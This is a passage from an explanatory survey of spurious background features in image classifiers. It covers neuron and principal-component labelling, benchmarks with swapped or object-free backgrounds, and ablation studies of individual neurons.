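The variance in the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks, and the gaps for individual classes correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data shape these biases far more than the training method does. That is plausible, but all the networks were tested on the same 20 photographs per class. If two of the ten low-ranked photographs are blurred, most networks will fail on them, and the class will have a similar gap in every network even if the background has no effect.

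The ranking may also sort images by object size. A neuron's activation is averaged over the image, so a photograph with more water will usually rank higher and show a smaller otter. Small otters are harder to recognize, which would make the gap look smaller than it should. *Corner Cases* (2025) raises a related concern, that remedies for spurious features are less well understood when the object's size and position vary.

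In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, so the networks did better without the spurious feature. For *car wheel* they were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the high-ranked photographs. These photographs show much of the car, and a car body is a core feature of several other ImageNet classes. Often the label is also incomplete, naming only one of two objects in the photograph. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

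The rankings and the noise test give different results for CLIP. In the noise test, zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity, but in the rankings, zero-shot CLIP models did better on low-ranked photographs than their accuracy on high-ranked ones would predict. Adversarially trained ResNets do comparatively badly by both methods. For CLIP, the rankings are probably better evidence because they use natural photographs, though these come from ImageNet and CLIP was trained on other data.

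Wang and colleagues also used the rankings to reduce the bias. They retrained only the last layer of five networks, on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs of each of the 357 classes. The gaps shrank by 10 to 20 points, to less than 5, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Training on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gaps. The retraining did not change how the penultimate neurons responded to water and mountains, so much of the bias must lie in the class weights, which determine how the network uses those responses.

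The method can also be applied to other datasets without new adversarial training. The team kept the robust network's neurons and trained a new last layer on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. They found important neurons that responded only to the background.

### How far to trust the labels

Singla and Feizi chose their 232 classes because one of two networks was especially accurate or inaccurate on them, which could have made spurious features look more or less common than they are. The extension to all of ImageNet largely removes this concern, because workers judged 14% of the pairs spurious in the first set of classes and 12% in the rest.

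The labels still cover only the top five neurons per class, so any of the 643 classes without a spurious label may have several spurious neurons ranked just below those five.

All the neurons also come from one robust network. Wang and colleagues argue that other networks rely on much the same features. In one test, they removed colour, texture or shape from the labelled regions, and the resulting losses for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer correlated at 0.72. The result supports their claim for the features on the list, but the test can't detect features that other networks use and the robust one doesn't. Since adversarial training seems to increase reliance on spurious features, the robust network may also rank them higher than a standard network would.

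A search that doesn't start from neurons can find other features. *SpurLens* (2025) uses GPT-4 to propose 32 possible spurious cues for a class, then measures how much each cue's presence affects a model's accuracy. It covers 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet, a dataset that came from a related search using principal components instead of single neurons. For *tench*, a fish, the cue with the largest effect was reeds for Llama 3.2 (22 points), fishing rods for LLaVA 1.6 (18 points) and reeds for GPT-4o-mini (5 points). The largest of 32 measured effects will usually be an overestimate, and these models read text as well as images. Still, the figures suggest that models with different training data can differ in which cues affect them and by how much.

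The workers' answers also have weaknesses. In the first study, workers explaining their answers used "highlighted", the label for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", the label for the feature attacks, only 29 times. The instructions told them to use the feature attack only if the red region covered several objects. But a worker who didn't notice that it did, as could easily happen with the cougar and the wires, would have no reason to check the feature attack.

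The question also has no right answer for a neuron that responds to a duck and water together. Workers have to choose one or the other, and a split vote may be the only sign that the neuron responds to both. For the mountain neuron on *Alpine ibex*, two workers said the red region was on the animal, and one of them mentioned its leg and head. Two others chose the background, and one chose a separate object. The pair was labeled spurious by three votes to two, the same label it would have received from a unanimous vote.

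Because most pairs are core, even occasional errors could make a noticeable share of the spurious labels wrong. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 pairs are truly spurious and that each worker is independently wrong 10% of the time. The majority would then mark about 39 core pairs as spurious, or 7% of all the pairs with that label. If the workers were wrong 20% of the time, the figures would be about 261 pairs and 36%. The project's website shows the individual votes, so anyone who needs reliable examples can avoid many of these errors by using only the unanimous pairs.

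Researchers now use the labels to check automatic methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the Salient ImageNet labels with the descriptions that LINE generates for neurons of a robust ResNet-50, using three classes with mainly core features and three with heavily spurious ones. These classes can illustrate the method, but because they come from the two extremes, they don't show how it would handle a pair like the ibex and its mountain.

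## Testing the classifier on images with changed backgrounds

If a classifier recognizes ducks partly by water, it should label some photographs of empty ponds *duck*, and it should make more mistakes on ducks away from water. One can happen without the other. For example, the invented duck classifier would label an empty pond *duck*, yet it still recognizes the duck on grass. Researchers therefore test classifiers on photographs of the background without the object, and on photographs of the object against a different background.

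### Principal components for one class

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) look for background features that can make a classifier predict a class even when the object is absent. They call these spurious features harmful. For example, a bird feeder is harmful for *hummingbird* if the classifier labels a feeder with no hummingbird as *hummingbird*, but not if it only makes the classifier more confident when a hummingbird is present.

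Ordinary test accuracy can fail to reveal this problem. ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so the mistake may never lower accuracy on its test set. The error is easier to notice when two classes share the feature. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the network labels many fountains *fireboat*.

To find such features, the team uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For every training photograph of class $k$, they compute each penultimate neuron's contribution to the class logit, $w_{kj}h_j$. They then apply principal component analysis to these contributions, which finds the direction along which the photographs differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, called a component, is a fixed mixture of neurons. If feeders raise the contributions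 of twenty neurons at once, a single component may capture the pattern.

Write $v_{lj}$ for the share of neuron $j$ in component $l$, and $\bar h_j$ for the neuron's mean activation over the class. The component's contribution to the logit of photograph $x$ is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\sum_j v_{lj}\,w_{kj}\big(h_j(x) - \bar h_j\big)$$

The first sum measures how much the logit rises for each step in the direction of the component. The second measures how far the photograph lies from the class average in that direction. The contributions of all the components add up to the difference between the photograph's logit and the class's average logit.

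Suppose there are only two neurons, and on one photograph they contribute 1 and 2 more than average to the logit. If the main component is (0.6, 0.8), the photograph lies 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 steps along it. Each step adds 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to the logit, so the component contributes 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08. The other component, (0.8, −0.6), contributes −0.08. The total is 3, which matches the neurons' combined contribution of 1 + 2.

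For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 components with the most variance and make a picture for each component by activation maximization, starting from plain grey. They keep the ten components whose pictures the network gives the highest probability of belonging to the class. For each of these, a researcher looks at the picture, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps. The component counts as spurious only if the picture mainly shows something other than the class object, the photographs consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps lie mostly off the object.

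One person did this for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components. A second person checked those and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so any that the first person missed stayed unmarked.

### Photographs without the object

The team next searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for images with high values of $\alpha_l$ that don't show the class object. Four ImageNet classifiers, three of them without adversarial training, labelled graffiti *freight car* and eucalyptus leaves *koala*. They also labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder *hummingbird*, although *bee* is an ImageNet class. The bees are stronger evidence than the empty feeders, because a classifier has to choose a label from its list, and the list has no correct label for an empty feeder.

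This search produced a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each photograph shows the spurious feature and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to assign it to the class. This selection guarantees that the four classifiers together get at least half of their answers wrong, so the benchmark can't show how often a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a feeder as a hummingbird.

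A small additional test used ten photographs each of bird feeders, flags without a visible flagpole, and buildings or canals without a gondola. The photographs were not filtered by any network's output. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders *hummingbird*, seven of the flags *flagpole*, and eight of the building or canal photographs *gondola*.

The benchmark's main score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random test photograph of the class gets a higher class probability than a random photograph without the object. A perfect classifier scores 1, and 0.5 means that the class probability doesn't separate the two groups at all. The table gives averages over the 100 classes, before and after a correction called SpuFix. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

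| Network | Training data | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Pretraining on the larger dataset probably helps because that dataset has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Some of the benefit disappears when the network is fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. Before fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-L scores 0.943.

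A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors. On *quill*, where the spurious feature is handwriting, the pretrained ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93, yet it labels more than 70% of the handwriting photographs *quill*. The AUC is high because it measures only how often real quills get a higher probability than these photographs, and they usually do. For *puck*, the AUC is 0.69 and the error rate is 100%. Pucks are often too small to see in the training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the object.

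SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class logit:

$$z_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of components that the two people marked as spurious for class $k$. The correction needs no retraining. To apply it to another network, the team finds the direction in that network's weighted activations that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training photographs. They then limit that direction's contribution instead.

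The robust network improves most, but its accuracy on ordinary test images falls by 0.6 points. In other networks, AUC usually rises by 0.02 or less. The benchmark is also somewhat biased towards the method, because the same values of $\alpha_l$ determined which photographs it includes. On the 30 unfiltered photographs, though, errors fell from 21 to 7.

Since $\alpha_l$ measures the distance from the class average, SpuFix removes only the part of a feature that is above average. If nearly every photograph of a class shows an ice rink, the average logit already includes the rink's contribution, and SpuFix does not remove that contribution.

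Other papers have built on the idea of using photographs without the object. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses Spurious ImageNet to test whether a system can detect images that belong to none of its classes. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for photographs that lead vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to report an object that isn't there. For three models and 380 kinds of object, it found about 950,000 such photographs in more than 19,000 groups of similar images.

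### Components and single neurons compared

Singla and Feizi's labels include no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. To find out why, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components for Singla and Feizi's network and compared them with the top five neurons.

The neurons often duplicate each other. For *badger*, three of the five have the same five top-activating photographs. The class with the most duplicates had 28 pairs of identical images among the top photographs of different neurons, while the highest count for the components was 10. For *hummingbird*, the top neurons all respond to similar photographs, and none of them picks out the feeder, although one of the components does.

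The most awkward case is *groom*, where four of the five neurons have nearly the same top photographs and similar heatmaps, but the workers labeled three of them spurious and one core. Three of these four labels were decided by three votes to two, so the difference probably reflects which workers saw which neuron. The components for *groom* separate the bride, the ceiling lights, and trees and bushes.

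This is a problem when counting spurious neurons. Five labels may describe only one or two features, and the count then depends on how many neurons share a feature. A feature spread over many neurons can also strongly affect the logit without any of those neurons ranking in the top five.

The number of features each method found is a poor guide to which method is better. The single-neuron studies found about twice as many, but they accepted any feature outside the object, while a component counted only if it produced the class on its own. The two totals also come from different networks, and one study looked at five candidates per class and the other at ten.

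Single neurons have advantages over principal components. A neuron is the same for every class, so one can check whether the water neuron that matters for *hippopotamus* also matters for *drake*. A component is computed from one class's weights and photographs, so it has no exact counterpart in another class. Ranking neurons by their mean contribution can also reveal a background that appears in every photograph of a class, which principal component analysis would miss because it finds only what varies. Components also have to be at right angles to each other, though real visual features may not be. For *lumbermill*, two pairs of components overlapped heavily, with tree trunks and planks in both.

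### Swapping the background

Most later experiments resemble the one Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues designed in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as *dog*, *insect* and *vehicle*, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

Pasting can cause errors by itself, because cut-outs have rough edges and keep traces of their original backgrounds. The team therefore compared two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and one with backgrounds from a random class. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on the random-class backgrounds for five networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for five trained only on the nine classes.

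Networks trained on images without any objects classified 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. So backgrounds contain plenty of information about the class, though this doesn't show how much of it a normally trained network uses.

For 87.5% of the objects, the team found a background that made the network predict the background's class. They searched for the worst background, so this figure is a poor guide to how the network handles typical ones. The paper also estimates that the network needs the background for about 35% of images. It classifies these images correctly when they are unaltered but gets them wrong when the object is pasted onto a random background. This estimate is probably too high, since the pasting itself may cause some of the errors and a random background can mislead the network.

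More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but their accuracy also fell less when the background changed. Training on objects with random backgrounds made networks depend less on the background, while adversarial training did not. Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) swap the backgrounds of training images automatically. They train a small network on a few hundred labelled images to separate objects from backgrounds, then fill the holes left in the backgrounds and combine them with different objects. They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds whose training images show every water bird on water and every land bird on land. Accuracy on the worst combination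 of bird and background was 33.4% with ordinary training and about 92% with the swapped images.

Large general-purpose models also did badly on that test. Without any training on the dataset, CLIP reached 31.5% on its worst combination. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL reached 70.6%, even when prompted to ignore the background. The background may not explain all of the errors, since the task also requires knowledge of which species count as water birds.

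### Smaller objects and unusual positions

The average object in ImageNet takes up about half of the photograph and sits near the centre. *Corner Cases* tests classifiers on smaller or off-centre objects, using a dataset called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. To make the images, the paper cuts out the rectangle around an object and uses an image generator to fill the hole. It then pastes the rectangle at a fixed size onto the object's own background or a random one, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The table shows accuracy in percent for objects in the centre. A small object covers one sixteenth of the image and a large one covers a quarter.

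| Network | Unedited photographs | Small, own background | Small, random background | Large, own background | Large, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 11.8 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6 | 40.8 | 5.3 | 72.7 | 45.5 |
| Hiera | 84.5 | 49.5 | 4.6 | 74.1 | 47.3 |
| MViTv2 | 83.8 | 41.4 | 5.4 | 70.5 | 48.0 |

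Changing the background lowers accuracy by 34 to 45 points when the object is small and by 12 to 27 when it is large. The newer designs are not consistently better than ResNet-50. ConvNeXt does best, perhaps because of its larger training set or its heavier data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Augmentation alone doesn't reliably help, since a ResNet-50 trained with a more elaborate augmentation recipe did better than a plain one in most conditions but worse on objects in the corner of a random background.

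Pasting may account for part of these gaps, because a rectangle matches its own photograph in colour and lighting, so its edges stand out less there than on a random background. Xiao's comparison avoids this problem because both of its backgrounds come from other photographs. On the other hand, the rectangle includes a strip of the original surroundings, which helps the network somewhat on a random background and so narrows the gap. Cutting along the object's outline instead raised ConvNeXt's gap for large objects from 12 to 25 points, though some of the automatic outlines were poor.

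A harder version places objects from ten classes, mostly dog breeds, on backgrounds from classes that the network can recognize from the background alone, such as *snorkel* and *volleyball*. ConvNeXt's accuracy on large objects in the centre fell from 83.2% on their own backgrounds to 45.4% on the new ones.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from every condition raised its accuracy on small central objects with random backgrounds to 54.6%, only 8 points below its accuracy when the objects had their original backgrounds. The network can evidently learn to recognize small objects against unusual backgrounds, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to encourage this.

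### How unusual the background is

A random background may be anything from slightly odd to absurd for the object placed on it. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measure how odd the background is and test 35 networks. They define the distance between two classes as the angle between their weight vectors, averaged over ten networks. They then paste objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which a person had removed the original object with an image generator.

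Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 networks, by 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the most distant. This may be because similar classes have similar weights, so a background that raises the logit of one tends to raise the other's. The pattern depends on how distance is measured, and the curves looked different when distance was based on the meanings of the class names. Some backgrounds, more often human-made settings than nature scenes, had the opposite effect.

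Six of the networks identified the correct class from the background alone in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right one.

In vision transformers, Bersch and colleagues also decoded a class from each patch of the image. For some misclassified images, many patches still pointed to the correct object. A rule that switched to the second-ranked class under certain conditions raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The team chose the rule's thresholds on the same images, so the gain on new images could be smaller. But the result suggests that the network sometimes detects the object despite an unusual background, then loses that evidence when it combines the patches.

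Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, asks whether the same backgrounds are difficult for different classifiers. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the one-to-one pairing of eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background that gave the lowest accuracy, then tested other classifiers on new photographs with that pairing. Their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

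Most of the drop came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without them, the effect was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion. So the study gives good evidence that these combinations are difficult for many networks, but much weaker evidence about backgrounds in general.

As a control, Li also pasted each object back onto its own background, and kept a classifier in the analysis only if its number of correct answers on 800 such images changed by no more than eight. Six of the 20 held-out classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, so cutting and pasting alone changed their accuracy by more than a percentage point.

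### From the classifier to the neuron

Accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds measures the whole classifier, so it can't identify which neurons cause a failure. If a network fails on ducks away from water, the cause may be the neuron whose most strongly activating photographs contain ponds, or dozens of others may each contribute a little.

For the penultimate layer, the logit gap provides a way to find out. If $\Delta h_j$ is the change in neuron $j$'s activation when the background changes, the gap between classes $a$ and $b$ changes by

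$$\Delta(z_a - z_b) = \sum_j (w_{aj} - w_{bj})\,\Delta h_j$$

so each neuron's share of the damage can be read off exactly. Some of $\Delta h_j$ will come from the paste, though, which a control like Xiao's or Li's could help to separate.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) works in the other direction, starting with an internal feature and building a test from it. It links the water jet, the known shortcut for *fireboat*, to one feature of a sparse autoencoder. To strengthen the shortcut, the training set includes only fireboats that activate the feature and lifeboats that don't. The test set still contains fireboats without jets, so a classifier that has learned the jet instead of the boat should fail on them.

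## Switching neurons off

Swapping backgrounds can show that a classifier depends on the water around a duck. Researchers use ablation to find out which neurons it depends on. They set a neuron's output to zero and test the network again without retraining it.

The effect of removing a penultimate-layer neuron on the logit gap can be calculated directly from the weights and activations. For a neuron in an earlier layer, measuring the effect requires running the network without it.

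### What to remove and what to measure

The simplest experiment removes one neuron at a time. Cumulative ablation removes more and more neurons, either in random order or by a ranking, such as the most selective first, and records the accuracy after each step. The random order serves as a control. If removing the ten highest-ranked neurons does no more damage than removing ten random ones, the ranking is a poor measure of importance. The reverse experiment keeps only the highest-ranked neurons and removes all the others.

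The result also depends on what researchers measure. Overall accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes, and both overall and per-class accuracy change only when a prediction changes. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also records the correct class's logit, probability and margin, which is the gap between its logit and the highest logit of any other class. Removing the feathers neuron from the invented duck classifier would lower the duck and *hen* logits by 1 each, so the margin between them would not change.

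Logits can also be misleading in transformers because layer normalization, a step that rescales activations, can hide a change in the logits that still affects the prediction. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), which removes groups of connected neurons, measures the drop in accuracy for transformers and the drop in the logit for convolutional networks.

### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues used ablation mainly to study memorization. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing the images, and then removed neurons in random order. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on unaltered CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

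The team then asked whether selective neurons matter more than others. They removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity index with the effect on the average test loss, a measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence. In the small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, as mentioned earlier. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. This relationship came mostly from the early layers, and later layers didn't show it. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were again no more important than the rest.

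Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's importance and might even harm a network. They warned that studying highly selective neurons, or visualizing them by activation maximization, could be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for classes, not for visual features such as fur or wheels, so they left open whether the result extends to neurons that detect features.

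### Damage to individual classes

Zhou and colleagues replied a few months later that the team had hidden the most interesting effect by averaging over classes. They ablated neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, and measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. The bed neuron comes from this study. Removing it lowered accuracy on *youth hostel* by 23 points, or 46 of the 200 test photographs that Places has for each class.

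Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on *waterfall* by 50 points and also lowered it on *fountain* and *hot spring*. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places, removing a single neuron never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but more than half of these removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The largest of 365 differences will often be large by chance. To check for this, the team rotated the layer's activations into random mixtures of neurons, set one mixture to zero and rotated the rest back. This harmed the worst-hit class less than removing a single neuron did, so the neurons specialize more than random mixtures do.

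Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons one after another, keeping the earlier ones off and choosing each time the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

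These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because overall accuracy is an average over all the classes. Suppose that removing neuron A lowers accuracy by 50 points on one of 365 classes and doesn't affect the others, while removing neuron B lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.14 points without A and by 1 point without B. By this measure B looks about seven times as important, even though the largest drop in any single class is fifty times as large without A as without B.

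In the same experiments, switching off more selective neurons caused a smaller drop in overall accuracy, as Morcos had found, but a larger drop for the worst-hit class. The second relationship may not be very strong. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) put the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the change in that class's accuracy at about −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Barrett and Morcos, who both worked on the original study, accept that some selective neurons are critical for a class but stress that many are unimportant.

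Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class a neuron's removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this from the neuron's selectivity for every class, using three copies of AlexNet. For neurons in two other copies, the model picked the right class out of 365 38% of the time.

### Comparing neurons within a layer

Averaging over hundreds of classes can't explain the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each. If switching off a neuron lowered accuracy on one of those classes by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, which would be easy to notice.

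Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, suggest that comparing neurons from different layers obscures the relationship. They trained fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. They ranked the neurons by how informative their activations were about the class and removed them cumulatively.

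When the team ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing random ones. Most of those neurons were in the first layer. Individually they carry little information about the class, but the second layer builds its class-specific features from them. Second-layer neurons are more informative but often duplicate each other, so the network can lose many of them without much harm. When the team ranked each layer separately, removing the informative neurons generally did the most damage, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

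This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also examined the layers separately and found no positive relationship. Batch normalization may account for some of the difference, because Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it, and Morcos's convolutional networks normally used it.

### Network dissection

A neuron's effect on a class is easier to understand if one knows what the neuron responds to. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to label neurons automatically, by comparing where they are active with where known objects appear. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined it with ablation in VGG-16 trained on Places. The labelling has four steps:

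1. Enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the image.
2. Mark the positions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1% over all positions and images.
3. Have a separate network, trained to outline objects, parts, materials and colours, mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears.
4. Give the neuron the concept whose area best matches the marked positions.

The score for a match is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a neuron's region has 1,000 positions, aeroplanes cover 3,000, and the two share 800, the IoU is 800 / 3,200, or 25%.

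One neuron in the last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9%, although Places has no aeroplane class. Bau and colleagues checked whether the neuron's highest activation in each ImageNet photograph exceeded a threshold. This test separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy when both groups counted equally. As with the monarch neurons, false alarms probably far outnumber hits, because only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are aeroplanes.

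*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the original 2017 work for its low scores. Even the best examples reached only about 30%, and few neurons exceeded 4%. The threshold partly explains these scores. In the example above, the neuron's region is so much smaller than the area covered by aeroplanes that the score could not exceed 33% even if the whole region lay on them. The paper also objects that a matching region doesn't show what the neuron does for the network's predictions, which has to be tested by ablation.

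### The ski resort neurons

Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer in turn. The four neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on the class *ski resort* responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow neuron alone lowered accuracy on that class by 9 to 10%.

The team then removed groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons using training photographs and measured the damage on separate validation photographs, so quirks of the validation photographs couldn't affect the ranking.

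| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for *ski resort* | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy differs between the two columns because they measure different tasks. In the middle column, the network only has to tell ski resorts from everything else, and both groups count equally toward its score. A network that never answers *ski resort* scores 50%, since it gets every other scene right. If the intact network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, its score of 81.4% means it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, a network that scores 53.5% recognizes only about 7%.

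The last row is harder to interpret. With only the ski resort neurons left, the network may mislabel many other scenes as *ski resort*. The score combines these errors with the ski resorts it recognizes correctly, so a score of 77.7% means only that it still recognizes at least 55% of ski resorts.

The pattern holds for other classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. The neurons with the clearest labels tended to be important for several classes, which is consistent with the bed neuron.

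Melander and colleagues ran a similar experiment on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the highest logit, then trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of neurons that contribute together. For *black widow*, they chose neurons from the two groups most closely associated with the class. Removing 2% of the neurons greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the chosen neurons, the network could recognize black widows and little else.

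When the team chose neurons by their activations instead, it had to remove more neurons to eliminate a class. This supports the distinction between what a neuron responds to and its effect on the output. The team used the ImageNet validation photographs both to find the groups of neurons and to test them, so the effects might be somewhat smaller on new images.

### Overlapping classes in small networks

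In small networks, researchers can remove each neuron and study the damage in detail. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) does this with an MNIST network that has 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network was 94.6% accurate. The table shows the effect of removing some first-layer neurons.

| Neuron removed | Overall accuracy lost | Effect on individual digits |
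|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mostly affects 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |

Neuron 19 is the closest to a class-targeted neuron, but switching off neuron 12 does far more damage overall. Training had hardly changed the weights of neuron 6 and three other neurons that the network barely needed.

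Meyes and colleagues (2020) examined how ablation changes the way a network separates classes. They trained three somewhat larger networks, one of them on handwritten Japanese characters, and removed a random half of the neurons in a layer. They then mapped each layer in two dimensions, placing images with similar activations close together. They measured separation by counting how many of each image's six nearest neighbours belonged to its class.

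Removing half of the first convolutional layer in the Japanese network lowered accuracy on one class by 30.9 points and on another by only 0.4. The classes remained about as well separated as before in the later hidden layers. The misclassified images, most of them from the worst-hit class, stopped forming separate clusters only in the output layer. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the most distinctive features survived while subtler ones were lost.

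Another possibility is that the damage moved a class's activations without mixing them with those of other classes. The output weights still fit the old positions, so they would assign many of that class's images to the wrong class. A two-dimensional map can't show whether this happened, because it leaves out most of the differences between activations.

### When removal helps another class

The gain for the digit 5 is not unusual. Zhou and colleagues found slight gains for some classes, usually ones with no obvious connection to what the neuron detects. In the audio network studied in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, switching off neurons tied to *classical* and *jazz* improved the results for *country* and *pop*.

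The duck classifier shows how this can happen. The table gives its duck logit minus its hen logit after removing different neurons. A positive value means that the network predicts *duck*.

| Neurons removed | Duck on water | Duck on grass | Hen beside water |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Water | 2.2 | 2.2 | −2.45 |
| Bill | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Water and bill | −0.3 | −0.3 | −2.7 |

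Without the water neuron, the classifier labels the hen correctly and still recognizes both ducks. This isn't enough reason to delete the neuron, since it may help to separate ducks from a third class or recognize ducks whose bills are hidden.

### Redundancy

The table also shows how ablation can underestimate a neuron. Suppose that nine in ten duck photographs contain water. Removing the water neuron doesn't change accuracy on ducks, and removing the bill neuron lowers it by 10 points, because only the ducks on grass are lost. Removing both lowers it by 100 points. The water neuron looks useless when tested alone, even though it adds more to the gap than any other neuron on most duck photographs.

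Meyes and colleagues found the same effect when they removed pairs of neurons from their small MNIST network. In one case, the network misclassified more than half the images of the digit 6 only after losing both neurons. Amjad and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 network in which 100 neurons of the last hidden layer were enough for full accuracy, but they had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify anything.

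Redundancy also means that other neurons may be able to replace those whose removal does the most damage. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from one of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a larger network, and then retrained the network. After a single pass through the training images, its top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right class was among its top five answers, was within one percentage point of the original. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's neurons, retraining brought accuracy to within four points of the original.

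Leavitt and Morcos note that ablation, or switching neurons off, tests a network whose other neurons learned to work with the missing ones. It can't show whether a network needed to learn such neurons in the first place, so some researchers instead train networks to have more or fewer selective neurons.

### Why zero may be the wrong value

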